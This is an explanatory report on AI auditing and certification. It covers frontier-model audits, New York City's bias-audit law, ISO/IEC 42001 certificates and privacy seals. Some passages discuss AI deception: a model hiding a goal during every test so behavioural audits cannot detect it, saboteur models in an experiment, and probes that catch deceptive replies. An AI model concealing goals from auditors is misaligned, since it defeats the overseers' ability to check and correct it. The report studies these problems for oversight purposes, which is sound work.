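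METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The researchers would look for causes of the behaviour in the model's training, which the July agreement left out.

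### What the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave METR access voluntarily, which was the usual arrangement at the end of 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that third-party assessment was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user.

California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have brought in third parties to judge developers' safety. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that SB 53, the law the state passed instead, still deals with catastrophic risk but relies on disclosure and incident reports.

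Laws like this also give auditors few standards to check against. They generally require companies to have a safety policy but may specify little about what it should contain. An auditor can then check whether Brackley followed its policy, but a company with a vague policy will pass more easily.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked at the rules in places with no leading AI developer of their own, including the European Union. They left out the United States and China. In laws, guidance and strategy documents up to 30 July 2026, they recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

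Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models or have them evaluated. Almost no public body that evaluated models had the power to act on its findings, whereas Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity.

The study is a working paper. It counts what governments have written down, not what they enforce, so its figures may make oversight look stronger than it is. They may also miss some of its effect, since a company can follow official guidance without being legally required to. A legal duty to evaluate also doesn't necessarily require a company to hire an outsider. Seth and Sankarapu note that a developer may be able to satisfy the letter of a law with its own documents and internal reviews.

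A government can require audits without passing a general law, by buying only AI that an accredited auditor has examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends this especially for health and defence. Such a rule would have little effect on developers that don't sell to governments, and some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, so far give little priority to selling anything.

### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

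Half a million dollars for a level 1 audit is a lot for a small developer, and the true cost may be higher. According to readers' comments on LessWrong, METR estimated that the AI it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack would have cost about $400,000 at public prices. OpenAI paid for that AI use. The estimate excludes salaries, but it is already within the range that *Frontier AI Auditing* gives for an entire level 1 audit.

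Supporters reply that automation should bring costs down, and that companies can save the expensive levels for the riskiest systems. An audit can also spare a developer's customers from each doing their own checks, which is a good argument for auditing models with thousands of business customers, though a weaker one when there are few. Voluntary audits are also unfair to careful developers, who pay for them while careless competitors don't, and this is part of the case for making audits compulsory.

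Companies also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or make their systems easier to attack. Other industries have ways to limit such risks. Before a merger, for instance, a small team may examine confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps the company's model private from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests private from the company, although only on small systems that Anthropic doesn't sell.

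Anthropic found nothing to remove from METR's review, which suggests that companies can share a good deal without harm. But if the evidence stays confidential, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the company, so the auditor's independence matters more.

It is hard to find independent auditors because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them own shares in AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. If all of a firm's clients paid the same fees, it would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Fewer than seven frontier developers may want an audit from the same firm, in which case it would have to find other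 work or accept a higher limit.

Auditors might also turn down the riskiest systems because they fear a lawsuit from a far richer company. Legal protection for auditors who act in good faith would help, as long as it didn't protect careless ones. Universities could supply more auditors, and specialist firms could work together under a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result.

Clear procedures might let less specialised auditors do some of the work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) wrote interview questions for everyone from a system's managers to the people it affects, a scoring grid based on good practice, and a template for the final report. They tried these on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts.

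The researchers report that the procedure uncovered problems specific to each system. Since they applied it themselves, the trials don't show whether another team would have found the same problems, or whether an experienced auditor would have found them without it. They define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and runs the system. That could include a colleague from another department, whose assessment would be first-party work under the definitions in this report's first section.

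### When a clean audit misleads

An audit can make matters worse if people rely on it for more than it established. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors before they collapsed. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise less than that.

For AI, Seth and Sankarapu argue that the gap is partly logical. If a model hides a goal during every test, an auditor who can only test its behaviour will see the same replies as from a model without that goal. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, however many tests the auditor runs. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it may be true, when the evidence can't support it, as in this example, or when an independent party can't reproduce the check.

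Seth and Sankarapu still accept behavioural tests as sufficient for measuring bias or for showing that a model has a dangerous ability. The argument also applies in full only to a model that hides its goal well, and some of the saboteurs in Anthropic's experiment openly stated their intentions.

Examining a model's internal activity may help auditors detect deception that the model hides. In research that Seth and Sankarapu cite, statistical tests on this activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. Even at the 95% rate, passing the test would cut the odds that a reply was deceptive about twentyfold. But the researchers needed the model's weights and suitable examples, which outside auditors rarely have, and a test that works on one kind of deception may fail on another. Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to settle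 the question on their own.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that every audit report state its assurance level and the assumptions behind it. This protects people who read the report, but not those who see only the company's description of the audit. Brackley's auditor might write that she tested one model for three weeks, found no serious problem, and accepted the company's statements about the other releases. Brackley's sales page could still describe all 31 releases as "independently audited".

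## New York City's bias audit law

Brackley could choose whether to hire an auditor, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Academics, civil rights researchers and state auditors have since tried to find out who complies, so the bias audit is one of the few governance tools whose adoption outsiders have measured in several ways.

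An employer may use the software to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

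The duties fall on employers, although most of them rent the software from a vendor. The law bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

### The impact ratio

The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the software passes to the next stage, and its impact ratio compares that rate with the highest group's:

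impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose Pellow, an invented hotel chain, uses software that passes or rejects applications. Its results for three groups might look like this:

| Group | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 54 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Asian | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.73 |

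Under the four-fifths rule, the ratio of 0.73 would generally count as evidence of adverse impact. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so Pellow could publish a ratio of 0.73, or even 0.30, and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. On its page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report a missing audit, summary or notice, but not a bad result.

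The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. It may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

When software scores applicants instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. If 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if Pellow interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 60 are men and 40 are women, then 12% of the men and 8% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.67.

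The city's rules specify the calculation but little else about the audit. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor must decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may even exclude data from particular periods if it discloses the exclusion.

### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, about four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They found the search frustrating. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports actually were. The researchers checked all the students' results and removed the mistakes.

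Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form that appeared to meet the law's requirements.

The count of notices is probably too low, because employers may send the notice directly to applicants and the students didn't apply for any jobs. The 5% audit rate may be too high as an estimate for similar employers. The researchers drew most of the sample from companies that hire Cornell graduates, but they also added employers because an earlier search had found their audits.

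Consumer Reports then emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The other three said it applied in some way, and two of them supplied an audit report that the students had missed.

### Null compliance

The 23 employers may well have been right. The law covers software only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means that an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

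Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Pellow needs an audit if it gives the score half the weight in its decisions and each of two interviews a quarter, but a rival that weights the score and two interviews equally does not. Each company decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and neither has to explain its decision to anyone.

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted no audit and an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law, because they don't know whether the law applies. The employer may not use such software, or may use it in a way that the rules exempt. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it deliberately hid or posted somewhere obscure.

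The search therefore provides very little evidence about the rate of compliance. The rate was only 5% if the law covered all 391 employers, but 100% if it covered only the 18 that had posted an audit. Some of the 18 may not have needed one. One posted its report with a long disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law didn't apply to its software.

If most employers fall outside the law, a missing audit is very weak evidence of a violation, because nearly all employers who aren't violating the law also post no audit. In the terms used for self-reports, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

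The absence of an audit could be more informative if the law were broader. Wright and colleagues propose that it cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give the result. Pellow and its rival would then both need an audit, and an outsider would only have to establish that they use the software.

### What 116 published audits contain

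Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The team, which included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, spent hundreds of hours on this because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one piece of software and one type of job as one audit. Some of the reports came from vendors instead of employers. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had posted a report.

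The audits often lacked basic information. In 86% of them, the researchers couldn't find the date the employer first used the software, although the law requires it. In 62% they couldn't tell which jobs the software was for, and in 3.4% they couldn't find the auditor's name.

Missing data about applicants is a bigger problem for the results. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those whose details were known. Each audit has to include the number of applicants with missing data, but the impact ratios exclude them.

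Suppose another 50 people applied to Pellow without giving their race. The audit would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, based on the 54 of 200 who passed. If all 50 were Black and the software rejected them, the true selection rate would be 54 ÷ 250, or 21.6%, and the ratio would be 0.72. If all 50 were Black and passed, the rate would be 41.6%, higher than the rate for White applicants.

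Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing details. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants who left a box blank are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28%. So the published ratios may be roughly right, but in many cases readers can't rule out a serious disparity.

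The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of data from real applicants if an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports did so. At least two of these audits couldn't show how the software treats applicants. In one, the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function, and in the other, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Real data also posed a problem, because auditors may pool results from several employers that use the same software. An employer can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from that employer. The researchers found apparently identical results in reports posted by different companies, including the airline JetBlue and the drug maker Pfizer. Pooling is a plausible and lawful explanation. But if Pellow's cut-off score were much higher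 than the other employers', a pooled audit could look good while Pellow's own selection rates were very unequal.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The ratio divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so a correctly calculated ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because the auditors had excluded some groups when choosing the comparison group.

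The collection offers some evidence about whether employers keep doing the audits. The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers or vendors may have skipped the second audit, stopped using the software, or posted a new audit that the researchers missed. Some replaced the old report at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could compare the two.

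Vendors and auditors sometimes drew bold conclusions from this material. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that software had "passed" even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing verdict.

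### Audits that nobody posted

Auditors know about audits that employers never published, which a review of published audits would miss. Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law for *Auditing Work* (2024). They had sent 42 invitations, and some of the auditors named on published reports declined to take part.

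Wright and colleagues, who drew on the same interviews, report that several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Clients might do this on legal advice, because publishing a low ratio could invite a lawsuit or an investigation by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The maximum penalty for a single violation that continues all year is $547,500, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

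The published results fit this account. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues analysed, only nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Auditors told the interviewers, though, that in their experience many products on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.

However, the 2.3% is a share of ratios, while the auditors were talking about whole products. Reports contained about 30 ratios on average. If 2.3% of ratios were low and scattered at random, about half the reports would contain at least one low ratio, and 53% of audits in the larger collection did. The gap between the published figures and the auditors' impressions is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears. The auditors' accounts of specific clients who withheld reports are better evidence, though they are anonymous and don't show how common withholding was.

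The interviews also help explain the poor quality of some audits. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. They disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and nine interviewees described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing system. They blame this partly on industry lobbying, which narrowed the definition of covered software until most companies considered theirs exempt.

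### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which also reviewed the city's AI inventory, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Unlike the academics, the Comptroller's staff could interview city officials and examine their procedures.

DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias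 audits under the law and carried out all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found apparently duplicated results.

Nobody had fully investigated the 17 potential violations. But even if only half were real, DCWP had missed most of the violations at companies it had chosen to examine.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the ACLU had published, so all of them had posted an audit. The Comptroller's review is therefore not an independent check on the academic studies' coverage, and the 17 cases don't include violations by employers that had posted no audit, who may be the worst offenders.

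DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other violations. Its commissioner told the city council in 2025, six months before the Comptroller reported, that it had not received a significant number of complaints. She also said that DCWP had no expertise in AI and had received no new money for the law, and promised an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

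The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by phoning 311, the city's information line, and posing as people with a complaint. The city misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if 311 routed every call correctly, DCWP might receive few complaints, because applicants who got no notice have no obvious way of knowing that software rejected them.

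In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But so few complaints got through, and it did so little checking of its own, that it would probably have seen none even if non-compliance had been widespread. Timko and Schmidt write that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint procedures and better reviews of bias audits, with technical help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all 17 cases fully.

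### Where each kind of violation shows up

The studies disagree less than their numbers suggest, because they could detect different things:

| What happened | Website search | Published audits | Interviews with auditors | State audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer posted a poor audit | Counted as an audit | Visible | Visible in part | Visible |
| Employer paid for an audit and hid it | Looks like no audit | Not visible | Visible, without names | Not visible |
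| Employer decided it was exempt | Visible only if it answers an email | Rarely visible | Visible in part | Not visible |
| Employer never heard of the law | Looks like no audit | Not visible | Not visible | Possibly visible through other agencies' cases |
| City lost a complaint | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible | Visible through test calls |

None of these methods could establish whether an employer that claimed an exemption was entitled to one. That would take an investigator with the power to ask how recruiters use the score and to look at their decisions. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to start such an investigation without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could investigate without a complaint but rarely did.

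### Changes in 2026

DCWP has agreed to use interviews and software demonstrations, which could finally test some claims of exemption. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, expects DCWP's enforcement in general to become more aggressive under Levine, with more money and staff. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) was still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" under Local Law 144 for low risk. Both publications are by lawyers who advise companies on such risks and so have some reason to stress them.

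New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how hiring software and other algorithms affect city employees. It uses Local Law 144's definition of the software and does not change the audit requirement or the employer's discretion.

Newer laws elsewhere do not require a similar audit. Illinois has banned AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, but has postponed its detailed rules. Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and also relies on notices. Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut will allow courts to consider an employer's bias tests in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to run them. Neither law requires employers to publish impact ratios, so researchers won't be able to repeat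 the New York studies there.

### The case for the law

The best defence of Local Law 144 is that its audits, though few and flawed, provide data that was not public before. Federal investigators would typically have needed a discrimination complaint to see such figures. Gerchick and colleagues have now published the results of 116 audits as an open dataset. Outsiders discovered the random scores, impossible ratios and missing applicants only because employers and vendors had to publish audit results. The Comptroller's staff caught DCWP's mistakes by reading the same public documents.

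The dataset is good evidence about the quality of published bias audits, but not about hiring software in general, because employers with bad results had reason to withhold them. It also cannot show whether discrimination has fallen since 2023.

Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues think the law may do some good by making employers measure their results and consider whether they need the software. One employer told them it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. This is a self-report, but unlike most evidence about governance tools, it describes a changed decision. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because they may have faced human recruiters instead, and no law requires employers to publish those recruiters' impact ratios.

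More employers might publish their audits if a good-faith audit gave them some protection from lawsuits. At present, posting a low impact ratio gives evidence to people who might sue the employer, and the city probably won't contact employers that post nothing. But legal protection would also make the audits less useful to applicants whom the software had treated unfairly.

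## Certification schemes

Under Local Law 144, job applicants have to find each bias audit and work out for themselves what an impact ratio of 0.73 means. A certificate is meant to spare people this work. A certifier assesses an organisation against a published standard, and a buyer only has to decide whether to trust the assessment. That decision depends on who checks the certifier and what the standard covers.

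### The chain behind a certificate

The main certifiable standard for AI governance is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC, published in December 2023. ISO doesn't issue certificates, so a company that wants one hires a certifier, usually a commercial firm.

The certifier's auditors first read the company's policies and procedures to see whether it is ready for the full audit. They then return to interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The company must correct any serious failure to meet the standard before it can get the certificate, but for a minor failure it needs only a credible plan to correct it.

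A certificate normally lasts three years. In each of the two years after the first audit, the certifier makes a surveillance visit, which is a shorter audit of part of the system. It does a fuller audit before renewal. If the company stops meeting the standard or refuses a visit, the certifier can suspend the certificate, usually for up to six months, and then withdraw it or narrow what it covers.

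National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check certifiers by inspecting their files and watching some of their auditors at work. They apply ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which forbid certifiers to sell advice on setting up such systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI, including what auditors must know about the technology and how certifiers should calculate the length of an audit.

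Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. This mutual recognition lets a buyer in Japan rely on a certifier that a German body has accredited.

The company pays the certifier, as the factories in Gujarat paid their auditors, and the certifier pays fees to the accreditation body. Accreditation adds the rechecks that Gujarat's old system lacked. But an auditor who knows that an assessor is watching will probably work more carefully than usual, whereas the recheckers in Gujarat's new system came unannounced.

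### A management system, not a model

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where training data came from. The organisation states which it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

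The standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum impact ratio. The organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, and the auditor checks whether the organisation made that decision properly and is following it.

If Hallam, the seller of tenant-scoring software, applied for a certificate, an auditor who sampled its impact assessments would find that staff had completed most of them after launch. Hallam might then make its release software block any model without a signed form. This would be an improvement, and Hallam could then get its certificate. A tenant still wouldn't know whether the scores were fair, because the auditor wouldn't be required to test them.

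Kim and colleagues, who designed the assurance procedure described in the section on third-party audits, borrow a distinction between process audits, which examine an organisation's governance, and technology-oriented audits, which examine what an AI system does. They argue that an assessment needs both. They concede that their own approach assumes good processes lead to better systems, and that proving this would take long studies across many fields. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 relies even more on this assumption.

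The closest precedent is ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. In *Position*, which calls for technical standards modelled on ISO's, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) credit it with helping companies put Europe's data protection law into practice. But they doubt that the approach transfers fully to AI. Rules about who may open a database change little over time, while a model can respond unexpectedly to prompts that nobody considered during certification. They want every AI system to carry a machine-readable label with measurements of bias, energy use and the origin of its data. Unlike a certificate for a management system, this label would describe the product itself.

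### Reading a certificate

Suppose that Brackley, the fictional developer of language models, puts "ISO 42001 certified" on its sales page. The certificate itself is one page long, and a careful buyer might read it like this:

| Entry on Brackley's certificate | What the buyer should notice |
|---|---|
| Standard: ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The certificate concerns a management system, not a model |
| Scope: development and support of the Brackley Assistant for business customers, London office | It doesn't mention the public chatbot, the research models or the office in Toronto |
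| Statement of applicability, version 3 | The excluded controls are in this document, which the buyer will have to request |
| Issued 20 March 2026, expires 19 March 2029 | Brackley should have had a surveillance visit by March 2027 |
| Certifier's name, certificate number and UKAS mark | The buyer can look up all three |

The scope of a certificate needs the most attention. Brackley released 31 models in a year, and perhaps six of them belonged to the Assistant. The rest could have come from teams that no certification auditor met. This is the abstraction error described in the section on third-party audits, except that here the sales page omits limits that appear on the certificate.

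A company can also narrow a certificate's scope by how it describes its role. A certificate for "the use of AI in customer support" may cover Brackley's use of other firms' software but not the models Brackley builds.

A buyer should be able to use the accreditation mark to find the accreditation body's public directory and check that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier may be accredited for quality management but not for AI, and one with no accreditation can still issue certificates.

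A PDF of a certificate looks the same after the certifier has withdrawn it, so the buyer has to ask the certifier or search a register to check that it is still valid. One such register is IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates. She can also ask Brackley for the latest surveillance report, which will show what the auditors looked at and what they found wrong.

Certificate counts are a limited measure of adoption because certificates differ in scope. ISO publishes yearly survey results on certificates to its management standards, but one corporate group may hold five certificates for five offices, another may hold one for the whole company, and a third may have certified only a minor product. A total for ISO/IEC 42001 would show how many certificates were valid on a given date. To calculate an adoption rate, a researcher would also need the number of organisations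 that build or use AI and the share of each one's AI systems covered by a certificate.

### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act requires something closer to product certification. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider (usually the developer) must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. The Act calls this a conformity assessment, and there are two main ways to do it.

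Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Under the other route, a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose, examines the management system and the technical documents. It can ask for the training and test data and run its own tests. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and carries out periodic audits afterwards.

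| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, essential infrastructure and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
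| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, set the dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. The rules had been due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to the products a year later.

A provider of hiring software, such as the one the hotel chain Pellow uses, will be able to assess its own product in Europe, whereas New York requires an independent auditor for the bias audit. A CE mark on such software is therefore a self-report, but it deserves more weight than a claim on a sales page because the provider must keep the supporting documents for ten years, the authorities can demand to see them, and fines for breaching the provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

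An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not replace either route, because the Act requires an assessment of each high-risk system, while the certificate covers an organisation's routines. Work done for the certificate may still help a provider with the assessment, and vice versa.

### A seal that marked the worse websites

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for long-term evidence on whether certified organisations behave better. Older evidence comes from privacy seals, which websites displayed to reassure visitors. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seal programmes as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe ran the best known of them.

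Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's members with other popular websites. He measured their behavior using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each registration form and counted the messages sent to that address. It also installed each site's downloads on an isolated virtual computer to check for spyware.

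| | Untrustworthy | All sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |

A site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. As evidence that a site was trustworthy, the seal had a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who knew the figures should have lowered her odds that a site was safe from 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1 when she saw the seal.

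Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to take up an offer are the ones the other side least wants, as when bad drivers want more car insurance than good ones. A website with dubious practices has a lot to gain from a seal that makes visitors trust it. If the certifier checked carefully, such a site would fail or have to reform. But TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices, so a bad site could get the seal about as easily as a good one.

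Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to learn that the seal was unreliable, which would explain why sites kept paying for it. TRUSTe's founding members were respectable companies, and their reputation continued to help later members. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 sites in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4% covers only the members popular enough to be in his sample.) This trend is weaker evidence than the main comparison because Edelman had to judge old members by their recent behaviour, which left out any dishonest sites that had since closed.

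TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, objecting that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The objection is fair, because TRUSTe's rules did not restrict how much email a site sent or what its downloads did. A site could therefore keep every promise in its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. TRUSTe certified something narrower than visitors probably assumed, which is also a risk with ISO/IEC 42001. TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its public list by mistake and had never been certified. Removing that site would lower the 5.4% to 5.3%. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

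TRUSTe's other defence was that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal. But a certifier can reject many bad applicants and still have worse members than average. Suppose that 1,000 sites apply and 100 of them are untrustworthy, four times the usual rate of 2.5%. The certifier rejects 120 sites, including 60 of the untrustworthy ones. Its check is clearly better than chance, yet 40 of the 880 sites it certifies are untrustworthy, or 4.5%, which is still above the usual rate.

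TRUSTe added that every certified site had to change something before it got the seal. If so, certification may have improved these sites even though they remained worse than others. Edelman's comparison can't show whether it did, because he didn't observe the same sites before and after they joined.

He also considered whether TRUSTe's members did worse only because they ran complicated sites, which have more ways to fail. When he compared only sites with registration forms or downloads, TRUSTe's members still did significantly worse.

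BBBOnLine, a stricter competing privacy seal run by the Better Business Bureau, seemed to do better. It required members to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 members in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, but the difference could be due to chance. Edelman writes that the result also holds for complicated sites, but his table shows a negative estimate for them, which could also be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

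### Rechecks that didn't happen

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, whose website had said that it recertified every company with a seal each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013.

*FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), PNRC's copy of a press article, records TRUSTe's reply that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those it was due to carry out. The companies affected had signed contracts for several years, and TRUSTe's chief executive said that 90% of such clients had two-year contracts and were reviewed every other year. If the 10% figure is right, TRUSTe completed thousands of rechecks on time. But a visitor who saw a seal could not tell whether that site was one of the exceptions.

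The skipped rechecks in the FTC's complaint probably don't explain Edelman's result, because he used the membership list from January 2006, when the period covered by the complaint was only beginning. His result suggests instead that the initial checks were weak.

The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe's own model wording for their privacy policies had described it that way. Visitors who cared about the certifier's independence were therefore reading outdated information about its status.

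TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each skipped recheck. By comparison, its largest clients paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal. The final order (FTC, 2015) bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, and each future violation could cost it up to $16,000.

In Edelman's account, no accreditation body oversaw TRUSTe's seal, so the case doesn't show how often accredited certifiers miss their surveillance visits. An accreditor could find missed visits by comparing a certifier's client list with its visit reports.

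### Certified without following the standard

ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is more similar to ISO/IEC 42001. Under both, organizations are certified for their management systems and don't have to reach a set level of performance, so a factory can hold an ISO 14001 certificate without cutting its pollution. Researchers have had decades to study whether ISO 14001 certification has an effect.

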